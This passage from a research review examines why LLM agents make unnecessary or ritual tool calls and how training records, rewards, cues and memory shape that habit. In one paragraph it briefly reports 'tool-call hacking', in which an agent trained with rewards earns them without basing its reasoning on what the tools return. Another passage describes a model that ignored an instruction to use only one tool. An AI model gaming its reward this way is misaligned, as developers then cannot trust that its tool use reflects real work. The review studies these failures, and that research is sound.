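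Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. This also suppressed calls the models needed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell at a rate of 42.4 percentage points for each call saved per task on hard tasks and 17.3 points on easy tasks, so even some of the calls on easy tasks had been useful. Given the same instruction, Llama-3.3-70B made 0.34 fewer calls per hard task with almost no loss of accuracy, and its accuracy on easy tasks rose slightly. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect.

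The models' internal activity contained better information about when to use a tool than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read this activity before the model began its response and predict whether the model would fail without a tool. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then began each response with a sentence saying, based on this prediction, whether the model needed a tool. Calls fell by 38%, with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. More than a third of the calls on this benchmark were therefore avoidable with little harm to accuracy, and they could be identified without hindsight.

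### When the search tool stops working

An agent can also keep calling a tool after its results have become worthless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool and questions that each required two facts to answer. The tool sometimes returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that asking couldn't affect the original attempt.

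When the tool failed, the agents labelled its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them without prompting. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

Continuing to search isn't always a mistake. In some versions of the experiment, the tool started working again after one to three failures, and the basic prompt didn't mention that the agent had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as an error. When the prompt included this information, the agents built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did answer, but usually with their last action. When given 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth, roughly doubling their tool calls without answering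 more questions correctly. Showing these agents a running count of useless results did not cause them to stop.

These searches meet the behavioural test for a ritual because the agents kept searching after correctly labelling the results irrelevant. The pattern was weaker in Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes stopped in response to the failures. It was also weaker when the irrelevant paragraphs were on the right topic. In that harder version, agents that had judged five results useless answered on 2–23% of questions. Zhang and colleagues created the failures artificially, so the rates may differ for tools that return incomplete or outdated information.

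### Changing the result to see whether the answer changes

Some models that work with images can zoom in on part of a picture before answering. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every close-up the models requested with one from a random part of the same picture. The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images.

| Model | No zoom tool | Real close-ups | Random close-ups |
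| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes did equally well with real close-ups, random close-ups and no tool, so its calls on this benchmark seem unnecessary. The large drops in the bottom three rows exaggerate how much those models needed the tool. With random close-ups, Qwen3-VL-8B scored far below its accuracy without any tool. It often wrote that the close-up didn't match its request and tried again, and 59.2% of its attempts reached the call limit. Forcing models to answer at the limit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

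Wang and colleagues separated the value of a result from these reactions by keeping everything up to a call the same and changing only the close-up it returned. They measured the model's margin, the probability it gave the correct option minus the highest probability it gave any wrong option. For DeepEyes, a real close-up raised the margin by an average of 0.412 and a random one raised it by 0.359, so most of the increase came from making a call, whatever the image showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real close-up raised the margin by 0.200 and a random one by 0.001, so the increase depended on the image's content.

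Even so, 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls came too late to help, when its margin in favour of the correct answer was already above 0.95. Wang and colleagues classified an attempt as "Calling Without Looking" if the model was already this confident before its first call, or if no close-up noticeably improved its margin. The label applied to 72.8% of attempts by DeepEyes, 70.7% by Qwen3-VL-8B, 58.6% by Qwen3-VL-4B and 34.6% by Mini-o3. They call such tool use a "syntactic ritual", although they tested how it affected the answer, not whether the models learned it from recorded trajectories.

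*CodeV* (2025) reports a similar test on V*. Masking the close-ups, removing them, or replacing them with noise or another part of the picture changed only about 1–5% of the comparison models' answers. It changed 8–10% of answers from CodeV, a model trained to make better use of its tools. But when its close-ups were missing or misleading, CodeV often reached the same answer by reasoning in text. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model had another way to reach it, even if it would normally have used the close-up.

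Agents that search for text can have the opposite problem and rely too much on results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a language model rewrote web search results to support a false answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents repeated false tool output in their answers even when their reasoning had noted the conflict. The results affected the answers, so these calls were not rituals.

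### Which stage of training causes the habit?

None of these rates measures the effect of imitation alone. Ye and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested models that their developers had already trained, and that training can include pre-training on general text, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Because their two models had similar rates, Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training objective rather than a lack of ability. But both models belong to the same family, so comparing them can't show which stage of training is responsible.

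Models can call tools too often even before they receive additional training as agents. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six models on When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where calling a tool is the wrong response. In one example, a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool instead of asking for the missing details. All six models were much better at making appropriate calls than at avoiding inappropriate ones.

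Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components, to find components associated with calling a tool and with not calling one. When the two groups were equally active on average, the models still tended to call. That balance point depends on how the researchers choose and average the components, so their further experiment is more convincing. They shifted the activity to cancel the measured bias, which raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4–17 percentage points in five of the six models, with little harm to necessary calls.

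This bias might come from pre-training, but the experiment can't establish that. The six models were already tuned to follow instructions, and the tuning data may have included examples of tool use.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can change how often models make unnecessary calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers encouraged excessive tool use during training. A more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without reducing accuracy. The habit may still have begun before reinforcement learning, since a reward can reduce a habit that began at an earlier stage.

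Reinforcement learning can also narrow an agent's choice of tools. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a research agent called DeepResearcher came to rely on fewer tools as it trained with rewards for correct answers and correctly formatted calls. They call it "tool-call hacking" when an agent earns such rewards without basing its reasoning on what the tools return. The narrower choice of tools is consistent with tool-call hacking, but an agent could also favour one tool because it works best.

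Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer produced the pointless zooming, but say that testing this would require training matched models that differ only in their reward. On 45% of Zhang and colleagues' questions, Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, also kept querying the broken tool until its budget ran out. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because the model wasn't given the same test before that training.

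The evidence about fine-tuning on trajectories is less direct. Gu and colleagues showed in their renaming experiment that imitation can tie an agent's calls to familiar action names, but they didn't count useless calls. Ma and colleagues trained one agent only to imitate GPT-5's trajectories. It scored 45.5 on a set of two-step questions, compared with 67.2 for their full method, which added reinforcement learning. Imitation alone produced a weaker agent, but these scores don't show whether it made more ritual calls.

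A direct test of whether models learn unnecessary calls by imitation would add a useless call to the training records at known rates. Suppose a model repeats a completed search in 20% of its attempts before fine-tuning. A developer could train three copies of it on the same successful trajectories, adding a repeated search to 0% of the trajectories for the first copy, 30% for the second and 60% for the third. If the copies learn the habit by imitation, they should repeat searches more often as the added rate rises. If they inherit it from the original model and fine-tuning has little influence, all three should stay near 20%. None of the rates reported above comes from such an experiment.

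## What do coding agents inherit from their training records?

Research on coding agents comes closest to the missing experiment, because developers often fine-tune the same student model on several different sets of training records. If students trained on less repetitive records repeat themselves less, at least part of the repetition comes from imitation.

Training records for coding agents start with bug reports or feature requests on GitHub that developers have already resolved. SWE-Gym, one collection of such issues, has 2,438 from 11 Python projects. A teacher model attempts an issue inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and returns their output. Outcome filtering then keeps the trajectories whose patches pass the issue's tests. *SWE-Lego* (2026) notes that standard fine-tuning gives every token in a trajectory equal weight.

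*From Patches to Trajectories* reports an audit of this pipeline on SWE-Gym with two teachers.

| | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing trajectories that used all 100 steps without finishing normally | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| File views in passing trajectories that returned to content already seen | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Issues with no passing trajectory | 70.2% | 64.7% |

The paper describes the trajectories in the top row as accidental passes. The teacher ran out of steps without declaring the work finished, but its final code passed the tests. Some of these patches may be correct, but the trajectory a student copies contains 100 steps of work and no example of stopping.

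The share of repeated views is far below the 68% of calls that Ye and colleagues' judge labeled removable on GAIA. The audit counts only file views that repeat earlier ones, so it misses irrelevant searches and unnecessary test runs.

A passing patch can also come from a shortcut. *SWE-Lego* filters out trajectories in which the teacher recovered the solution from the project's Git history, because a student could learn to look there too. But if filtering leaves only trajectories in which every test run passes, the student gets no examples of how agents respond to a failure. *SWE-Next* (2026) therefore describes a training set with both "clean" successes and "recovery" successes, in which at least one test failed before the final repair.

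### Turning a patch into a graph of facts

The usual pipeline doesn't use the reference patch, the fix a human developer wrote. *From Patches to Trajectories* proposes P2T, which uses this patch to judge individual steps. Simply showing the teacher the patch would produce trajectories with edits that nothing in the history justifies, much like the responses Kim and colleagues' model wrote when it could see the solution.

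P2T first turns the patch into a graph of what a solver has to learn and do. One language-model agent reads the patch and proposes facts about the code, each with a file view or command that would reveal it. It also proposes milestones, such as a script that reproduces the bug, a plan and the edit itself. Another agent deletes anything that gives away the answer. The program then links each item to its prerequisites. The median graph has 18 items, and about two thirds of all items are facts that a solver can learn by reading files alone.

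One worked example comes from moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services. A function that lists security rules ignores the user's filter, and the reference patch fixes this by changing one line. The graph includes the facts that the faulty line reads the filter with `_get_param` and that a neighbouring function uses a different helper. The checking agent deleted a proposed instruction to call that helper on the faulty line, because this was the patch itself.

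P2T then builds a new trajectory in short segments:

1. The teacher, which can't see the patch or the graph, writes several possible continuations of ten steps each.
2. A curator that can see the graph may replace one step in a continuation, after which the teacher carries on without help.
3. A leakage check rejects the replacement if it names a file or function that has not yet appeared in the trajectory, or if an LLM judge finds that its reasoning doesn't follow from what the agent has seen.
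4. P2T scores each continuation's progress through the graph and keeps the shortest one above a minimum score.
5. It adds the first part of that continuation to the trajectory and repeats the process until the teacher submits a patch, which still has to pass the tests.

A step's progress score is the number of items it newly establishes divided by the number available. An item becomes available once the trajectory has established all its prerequisites. A step that establishes an item too early, such as a fix plan before any analysis of the bug, scores zero.

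In the moto example, four facts were available when the teacher produced an empty thought. The curator replaced that step with a search for how the neighbouring function reads its filters, which established one of the four facts and scored 0.25. Two later steps by the teacher established one of five available facts and one of four, bringing the total to 0.70. Another edited continuation also scored 0.70 but used 5,400 tokens instead of 4,300, so P2T kept the shorter one. The trajectory then reached the correct one-line fix. In the original attempt, the teacher spent about 100 more steps changing other parts of the library and broke an existing test.

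### Better steps or more issues?

The students were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers screened. The table shows the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per issue. The "same number" column shows results for a control that limits P2T to a random sample as large as the ordinary set of passing trajectories.

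| Student and teacher | Passing trajectories | P2T, same number | P2T, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6%, $0.92 | 42.4%, $0.85 | 50.4%, $0.78 |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4%, $0.94 | 39.2%, $0.89 | 49.0%, $0.81 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0%, $0.92 | 37.6%, $0.87 | 43.2%, $0.78 |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8%, $0.93 | 36.6%, $0.86 | 42.8%, $0.80 |

Students trained on all of P2T's trajectories solved up to 10.8 percentage points more issues at about 15% lower cost. With equal numbers of trajectories, the gain shrinks to between 0.8 and 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 issues. Each student attempted each issue only once, so any one of these differences could be chance. However, success rose and cost fell in all four comparisons, and in four more on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues.

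Even the size-matched control doesn't isolate the quality of the steps. P2T can produce trajectories for issues that the teacher failed to solve alone, so a random sample of its output includes harder issues. But extra computing time doesn't explain the full gain. The developers also had the teacher make four attempts at every issue and kept the shortest passing one, which took about 20% more computing time than P2T. The 32B student trained on those trajectories solved 43.2% at a cost of $0.86.

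Counting the redundant steps in the records doesn't show whether the student learned those steps from them or would solve more issues without them. P2T changed the records the student trained on and kept the base model, training procedure and scaffold the same. On solved issues, the 32B student trained on P2T's trajectories reread files 19.5% less than one trained on ordinary passing trajectories. No curator was present while the students worked on these issues, so the difference in rereading must have come from training. The comparison doesn't show how much either student reread before training.

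It also doesn't show that less rereading caused the higher scores, because P2T changes many things at once. Two further tests help separate these changes. When P2T chose randomly among equally effective continuations instead of taking the shortest, the average trajectory grew from 72.5 to 77.8 steps, and the 32B student's score fell from 50.4% to 48.8%, a difference of eight issues. Removing the leakage check lowered the score much further, to 43.2%. In this experiment, copying unsupported leaps seems to have hurt the student more than copying extra steps.

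### The same issues with different records

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built every training set from five attempts by the same teacher, GLM-5.1, at each of the same 300 issues. They trained on all 1,500 trajectories in each set, without filtering out failures.

SWE-Trail uses earlier attempts at an issue to decide where a new attempt needs attention. On one Rust issue, the agent in every failed attempt had edited the code and then kept reading without running any tests. When a new attempt reached the same point, SWE-Trail had the teacher, which never saw the earlier attempts, propose several next actions. It copied the workspace, tried reading further in one copy and running the tests in the other, and continued from the copy where the agent made better progress.

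Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary independent attempts and with a version of SWE-Trail without access to earlier attempts. They trained a 124-billion-parameter student three times on each set and tested it on two benchmarks of GitHub issues, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

| How the teacher's attempts were collected | Attempts that succeeded | Student on Multilingual | Student on Pro |
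| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 292 | 63.33% | 41.22% |
| SWE-Trail without earlier attempts | 329 | 63.44% | 41.95% |
| SWE-Trail with earlier attempts | 345 | 65.67% | 42.82% |

The version without earlier attempts produced 37 more successful trajectories than independent sampling, but its student gained only 0.11 points on Multilingual. The number of successful trajectories therefore poorly predicted their value as training data.

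Using earlier attempts also reduced repeated file reads in the records, from 7.59 to 7.01 per trajectory. The student trained on these records repeated fewer reads on both benchmarks. This agrees with the P2T result, although the change in the records was small.

The effect on solved issues is less certain. All three students trained on the full SWE-Trail set beat all three trained on independent attempts, which gives a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three runs on each side. Against the version without earlier attempts, the 95% intervals for the gain ran from −0.2 to 4.6 points on Multilingual and from −0.8 to 2.5 on Pro. A smaller student, Qwen3-14B, also showed gains.

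In another condition, the teacher could read advice based on the earlier attempts, and this advice stayed in the training records. The student scored 1.33 points below independent sampling on Multilingual and 2.78 points below on Pro. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on advice it no longer received, which would be a trigger error from imitation. Deleting the advice from the records after collection helped on Pro but hurt on Multilingual, perhaps because the teacher's reasoning still depended on it.

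### The same model with different tools

Repetition can also come from the scaffold. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, searched 1,200 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified for three kinds of waste: rereading code already shown in full, rewriting nearly identical scripts, and rerunning the same tests without changing the patch. At least one kind occurred in 79–98% of tasks, depending on the agent, and together they accounted for 6.9–22.8% of the cost. In one successful attempt, the agent ran the same test eight times without changing its patch and hit the same module error each time.

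The waste varied sharply even with the same main model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three behaviours accounted for 6.9% of the cost in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 21.2% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source scaffold that works through shell commands. Near-duplicate scripts were about six times as frequent in Mini-SWE-Agent.

Much of this difference comes from the tools. Shell commands for editing may give little feedback or fail silently, so an agent has reason to reread the file, whereas Claude Code's editing tool shows the updated code. But Claude Code also sends subagents to explore the project, and they return summaries instead of code. Half of its repeated reads occurred when the main agent opened code that only a subagent had seen. These reads are repeats in the full record, but the main agent may still need them.

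If a teacher checked every edit because its tools gave poor feedback, a student trained on its trajectories could learn to do the same and continue after a developer gives it better tools. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a developer should compare teachers within the same scaffold before attributing a habit to the model.

A useful step can also produce a lot of useless text. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 trajectories from Trae Agent, a coding agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet. They found waste in almost all of them and sorted it into three types: irrelevant text, repeated text, and text that no longer mattered. In one example, the output of a test run took up 1,995 tokens, mostly listing tests that had passed. The useful information was that one test had failed, and a 259-token summary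 preserved it.

The AgentDiet tool has a cheaper model shorten the text of old steps while the agent works. It cut input tokens by 39.9–59.7% and total cost by 21.1–35.9% without reducing the agent's success. These figures measure removable text, so they don't mean that half of the agent's actions were superfluous. AgentDiet also leaves the agent's policy unchanged. A student model fine-tuned on the shortened histories would get shorter inputs, but it would still learn to imitate the same actions unless the developer removed some of them too.

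Xiao and colleagues first tried to have the agent shorten its own history. In one test, they told Claude 4 Sonnet to use only an erase tool, but it kept investigating the bug. They suggest that it may have memorized the standard repair procedure during training. A general failure to follow instructions could produce the same behavior, and we can't tell from this example which stage of training was responsible.

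### Switching habitual steps on and off

Many coding agents reproduce the bug before editing, write their own tests and run tests before submitting. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined whether these steps help by prohibiting three agents from running tests or project scripts and leaving the project's dependencies uninstalled. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used prompts to encourage or discourage new test files. None of these experiments retrained a model.

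| Step | Model | Issues | Solved with less of the step | Solved with more of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200 | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Running code | GPT-5.2 | 200 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Running code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 200 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Writing test files | GPT-5.2 | 500 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Writing test files | Gemini 3 Pro | 500 | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| Writing test files | Kimi K2 Thinking | 500 | 60.8% | 63.4% |
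| Writing test files | DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 500 | 58.2% | 60.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the reduction in token use could be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, used 56–62% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write test files.

These results don't establish that the steps are useless. Lin and colleagues considered a difference of up to five percentage points small enough to ignore, and only one of their six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a larger one. When they blocked Claude Code's test commands outright, it solved 63 of 100 issues, and 67 when it could run them freely. Chen and colleagues' results for Kimi and DeepSeek are also compatible with losses of about six points.

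A small overall change can also hide a larger loss on some issues. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it solved 28 that it had previously failed and failed 49 that it had previously solved, a net loss of 21. It had a net gain of 12 on the other issues, so the overall loss was nine. The 373 issues are not a random sample, because the model's own behaviour determined which issues were included, but the pattern suggests that its tests sometimes helped.

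The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training, which would give them less need to run code. SWE-bench Verified consists of GitHub issues that developers had already resolved, so Qwen2.5-Coder could have seen the fixes even though, as Lin and colleagues point out, its training data ended before the benchmark's release. Qwen also solved so few issues that we can learn little about stronger models from the comparison.

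One reason for the small effects is that the agents' own checks often missed the error, so running them didn't help the agents fix it. When Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed to solve an issue, 81–100% of their patches had passed the checks that the agent ran. Many test files also check very little automatically. Chen and colleagues analysed files from five models, and in all five, statements that print values outnumbered those that check a condition.

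Claude Code reproduced the bug in 55% of its successful attempts, but only 48.8% of these runs gave it useful information. It edited a correct file in over 95% of cases with or without running code. In the P2T experiments, however, reproduction scripts made a large difference. For teachers that already had the graph's facts about the code, adding a script raised the share of issues solved from 65% to 84% for Qwen3-Coder and from 61% to 89% for GLM-5. The agent that wrote those scripts had seen the reference patch and the tests, so the scripts were probably much better than ones an agent would write on its own.

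Reasoning about what code should do can matter more than running it. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, which makes an agent reason explicitly about the code at each of four stages. The full system solved 68% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro issues, compared with 53% when the reasoning was switched off at all four stages. The largest gain from a single stage came from having the agent work out inputs and expected outputs before writing its tests, which raised the share solved from 61% to 68%.

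Suppressing a habit with a prompt for one attempt doesn't show what happens when the habit is missing from the training records. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) provides some evidence by fine-tuning student models first on trajectories without code execution, then on trajectories with it. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 46.8% of issues after the first stage and 52.7% after the second, and the 14-billion-parameter student went from 54.5% to 60.8%. The students could therefore solve many issues before they were fine-tuned on examples of running code. The later gain may come from those examples or from more training, and giving a student the same amount of extra training without code execution would help separate the two.

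## Do agents call a tool because of the task or because of a cue?

A coding agent that runs the tests after correcting a typo may have learned to test before every submission, or it may be responding to something in the prompt. Counting unnecessary calls can't distinguish these explanations. To find out whether a cue is responsible, an experimenter can give the agent the same task with and without the cue and compare how often it calls the tool.

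Yang and colleagues ran this test on agents they had trained themselves, so they knew which cues had accompanied which tool. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which searching helps answer, and 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, which Python helps solve. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

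Three of the tags suggested search: a line giving a web index as the question's source, the word REFERENCE, and an instruction to mark the final answer in a particular format. The format instruction is only loosely connected to search, through systems that retrieve documents before answering. The other three suggested code: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word CODE.

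### What counts as spurious

Yang and colleagues define spurious tool use by two conditions. For a question x, a cue c and a tool T:

π(T | x, c) ≫ π(T | x)

P(correct | x, T) ≤ P(correct | x, not T)

The first condition means that the cue makes the agent much more likely to choose the tool. The second means that using the tool gives no advantage. The second condition covers both harmless and damaging calls, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

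The experiment measures the first condition by subtracting the rate of tool use without the cue from the rate with it. The question stays the same, so this difference is the effect of intervening on the cue. Yang and colleagues rely on the choice of task for the second condition, since a web search should not help with these mathematics problems.

The table shows how often agents searched on mathematics problems after training on data where every factual question had the tag. The training data did not include GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

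| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web index | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| REFERENCE | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

After reinforcement learning on tagged questions, the tags raised the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath. The same tags changed the rate by at most 0.4 points before training and at most 1.8 points after the same training without tags. The effect therefore came from training on tagged questions, not from the base model or from the tags' meaning alone.

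A developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the extra searches. The web index tag raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-format instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the 9.5-point rise in searches, so the added searches probably don't explain all of it.

During training, the tag and the content of the question always indicated the same tool. A policy that used search on factual questions would have earned the same reward as one that used search on tagged questions. Only a tagged mathematics problem could have distinguished the two policies, and the training set had none.

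Yang and colleagues then added the answer-format instruction to some mathematics problems. When these made up 10% of the questions with the instruction, the effect on DeepMath fell from 21.7 to 12.1 points. At 20% it was 11.7, and at 30% it disappeared. They trained only one agent at each setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But a developer who knows about a misleading cue may be able to break its link with a tool by adding the cue to enough tasks that don't need the tool.

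### Why the code tags did almost nothing

Tags suggesting code had little effect when they accompanied the mathematics problems in training. The largest increase in Python calls on factual questions was 5.2 points, when the tag was the opening line of a script. An agent trained without tags showed an increase of 4.1 points in the same test.

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. Over 30 training updates, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. But the code tags might instead have been weaker cues. To separate the two explanations, they swapped the tags, attaching the code tags to factual questions and the search tags to mathematics problems.

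| Meaning of the tag | Attached to factual questions: extra searches on mathematics | Attached to mathematics: extra Python calls on factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests search | 7.7 to 39.2 points | −1.2 to 2.2 points |
| Suggests code | 0.0 to 3.5 points | −0.3 to 5.2 points |

The search tags had no clear effect on mathematics problems, where the agent had made little progress. The code tags had little effect even on factual questions, where the agent had learned to search. In these runs, a tag had a strong effect only when its meaning matched a tool that the agent had learned to use. Yang and colleagues infer that agents may become more susceptible to misleading cues as they get better at using tools.

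The evidence for the first requirement is weak. The agent learned to use only one of the two tools well, so some other difference between search and Python could explain the result. A longer training run in which mathematics also improved would be a better test. The answer-format instruction fits the second requirement awkwardly, because it doesn't mention searching but had the largest effect on DeepMath. It was also the only tag placed after the question rather than before it.

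All these results come from one small model and one training run per condition. Differences of a few points could be chance, but the largest effects are far outside the range of the controls. The tags were also artificial and, in the main experiment, perfectly correlated with the type of question. Cues in real prompts, such as a file extension or a customer's phrasing, probably predict the right tool less reliably.

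### Charging for unnecessary calls

To discourage harmless searches as well, Yang and colleagues added a penalty. During training, the model GPT-5 Nano judged each call from the question, the tool and the text the agent sent to it. It labelled a call necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool, so double-checking counted as unnecessary. The total reward was:

R = R_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

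R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore earned 0.5 with one unnecessary search and 0 with two, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls.

Agents trained with this penalty searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, whether or not the tag was present. On tagged GSM8K problems, they scored 91.8–92.8%, compared with 81.6–86.4% for agents trained with the same tags but no penalty. On tagged DeepMath problems, they scored 55.2–58.6%, compared with 48.8–56.4% for the agents trained without the penalty.

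It is less clear what the agents had learned. Training still contained no tagged mathematics problems, so the judge could not penalize a search on one. The agents may have learned to recognise when a search is necessary, or they may have learned to search less on everything, including factual questions. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics tests, where either would produce the same results, so their results do not show whether the agents kept their useful searches.

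### Would imitation have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have repeated this test with behaviour cloning. Doing so would involve planting a tag in recorded trajectories, fine-tuning a student on them, and counting the student's tool calls with and without the tag.

The effect could be broader under imitation. If Yang and colleagues are right that a model must learn the tool first, reinforcement learning links a cue to a tool only when using that tool brings more reward. Behaviour cloning makes every recorded call more likely in its context, even if the student can't yet use the result. A cloned student might therefore link the code tags to Python without getting any better at mathematics.

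The nearest evidence comes from the renaming experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the cue is an action's name. They tested the same models before and after fine-tuning on trajectories, which shows the effect of imitation more clearly than comparing different models would. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original action names, but lowered it from 47 to 36.5 with synonyms and from 52 to 37.5 with meaningless tokens.

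After actions were renamed, some fine-tuned agents kept trying to call them by their old names. Others still did better than the same models without fine-tuning, so they had also learned something about the tasks. But renaming only tests whether an agent can still act when a familiar cue disappears, not whether adding a cue triggers a call the task doesn't need.

Models trained to write single function calls show a similar dependence on names. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the function and parameter names in a test with random strings. The performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a model fine-tuned for function calling, fell sharply, although the descriptions still explained what each function did. They then trained their own model with random names, changing the correct answers to match, so that it had to rely on the descriptions. Its performance fell much less when the test names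 changed.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) applies a similar remedy to trajectories by rewriting the tool names and documentation in the training data. This should make the student rely less on names, but it does nothing about cues the developer didn't think to vary.

A tool list can become a cue to call a tool if nearly every training example ends in a call. As Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the right function, the models became worse at recognising requests that none of the available functions could handle. They added 7,500 examples of such requests to a training set of about 60,000.

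It is also unclear whether imitation is generally more vulnerable to planted cues than other training methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from judgements about which responses are better or acceptable. Those two methods were sometimes more robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex, context-heavy tasks. None of the tasks involved choosing a tool.

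### Misleading memories

An agent can also pick up misleading patterns from past trajectories without being trained on them. Many agents store records of earlier attempts and, when they start a new task, retrieve similar ones and add them to the prompt.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld. Across the stored attempts, going to the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success, but many of those tasks involved cooling something, and the correlation falls to 0.03 after controlling for task type. An agent makes an effect error if it concludes from the records that going to the fridge first leads to success. Memory can also cause trigger errors, as when an agent goes to the microwave because a retrieved record mentions one.

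In the fridge example, the records include the confounder, which is the type of task. In other cases the confounder is missing, for example when the records don't show which attempts came from a stronger policy.

Choosing which attempts to store can also create a false correlation, an effect called collider bias. Suppose an attempt is short if the agent searches well or if the object happens to be nearby, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. If the memory keeps only short attempts, the agent searched well in every stored attempt with a distant object, but in only half of those with a nearby one. A distant object therefore looks like a sign of good searching. Storing only successful trajectories can have the same effect.

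The researchers planted all three kinds of pattern in the records of several memory systems. They then asked the agents questions during or after a task, such as whether an attempt that began at the fridge would succeed. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld. A-Mem is a memory system that retrieves records by similarity, and CAMEL is the remedy the paper proposes. The last three columns give the "spurious reasoning ratio", which is higher when the agent relies more on the planted patterns.

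| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Confounder in the records | Confounder missing | Collider bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| A-Mem with CAMEL | 83.9% | 20.5% | 42.5% | 14.8% |

Memory greatly improved accuracy on ordinary tasks, but the agent also relied on the planted patterns far more often. Some of that increase follows from the design, because the patterns were stored only in the memory and a model without it had no access to them. Many of the questions also called for a prediction or an explanation rather than an action, so these ratios don't measure how many unnecessary actions the patterns would cause.

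CAMEL changes the memory system without retraining the model. A-Mem represents each record as a list of numbers, h, and retrieves the records whose numbers best match the current query. CAMEL instead stores h − μ, where μ is the average h of the records already written in the same step. This removes what those records have in common, such as the room or the type of task. The first record in a step gets no correction because there are no earlier records to average.

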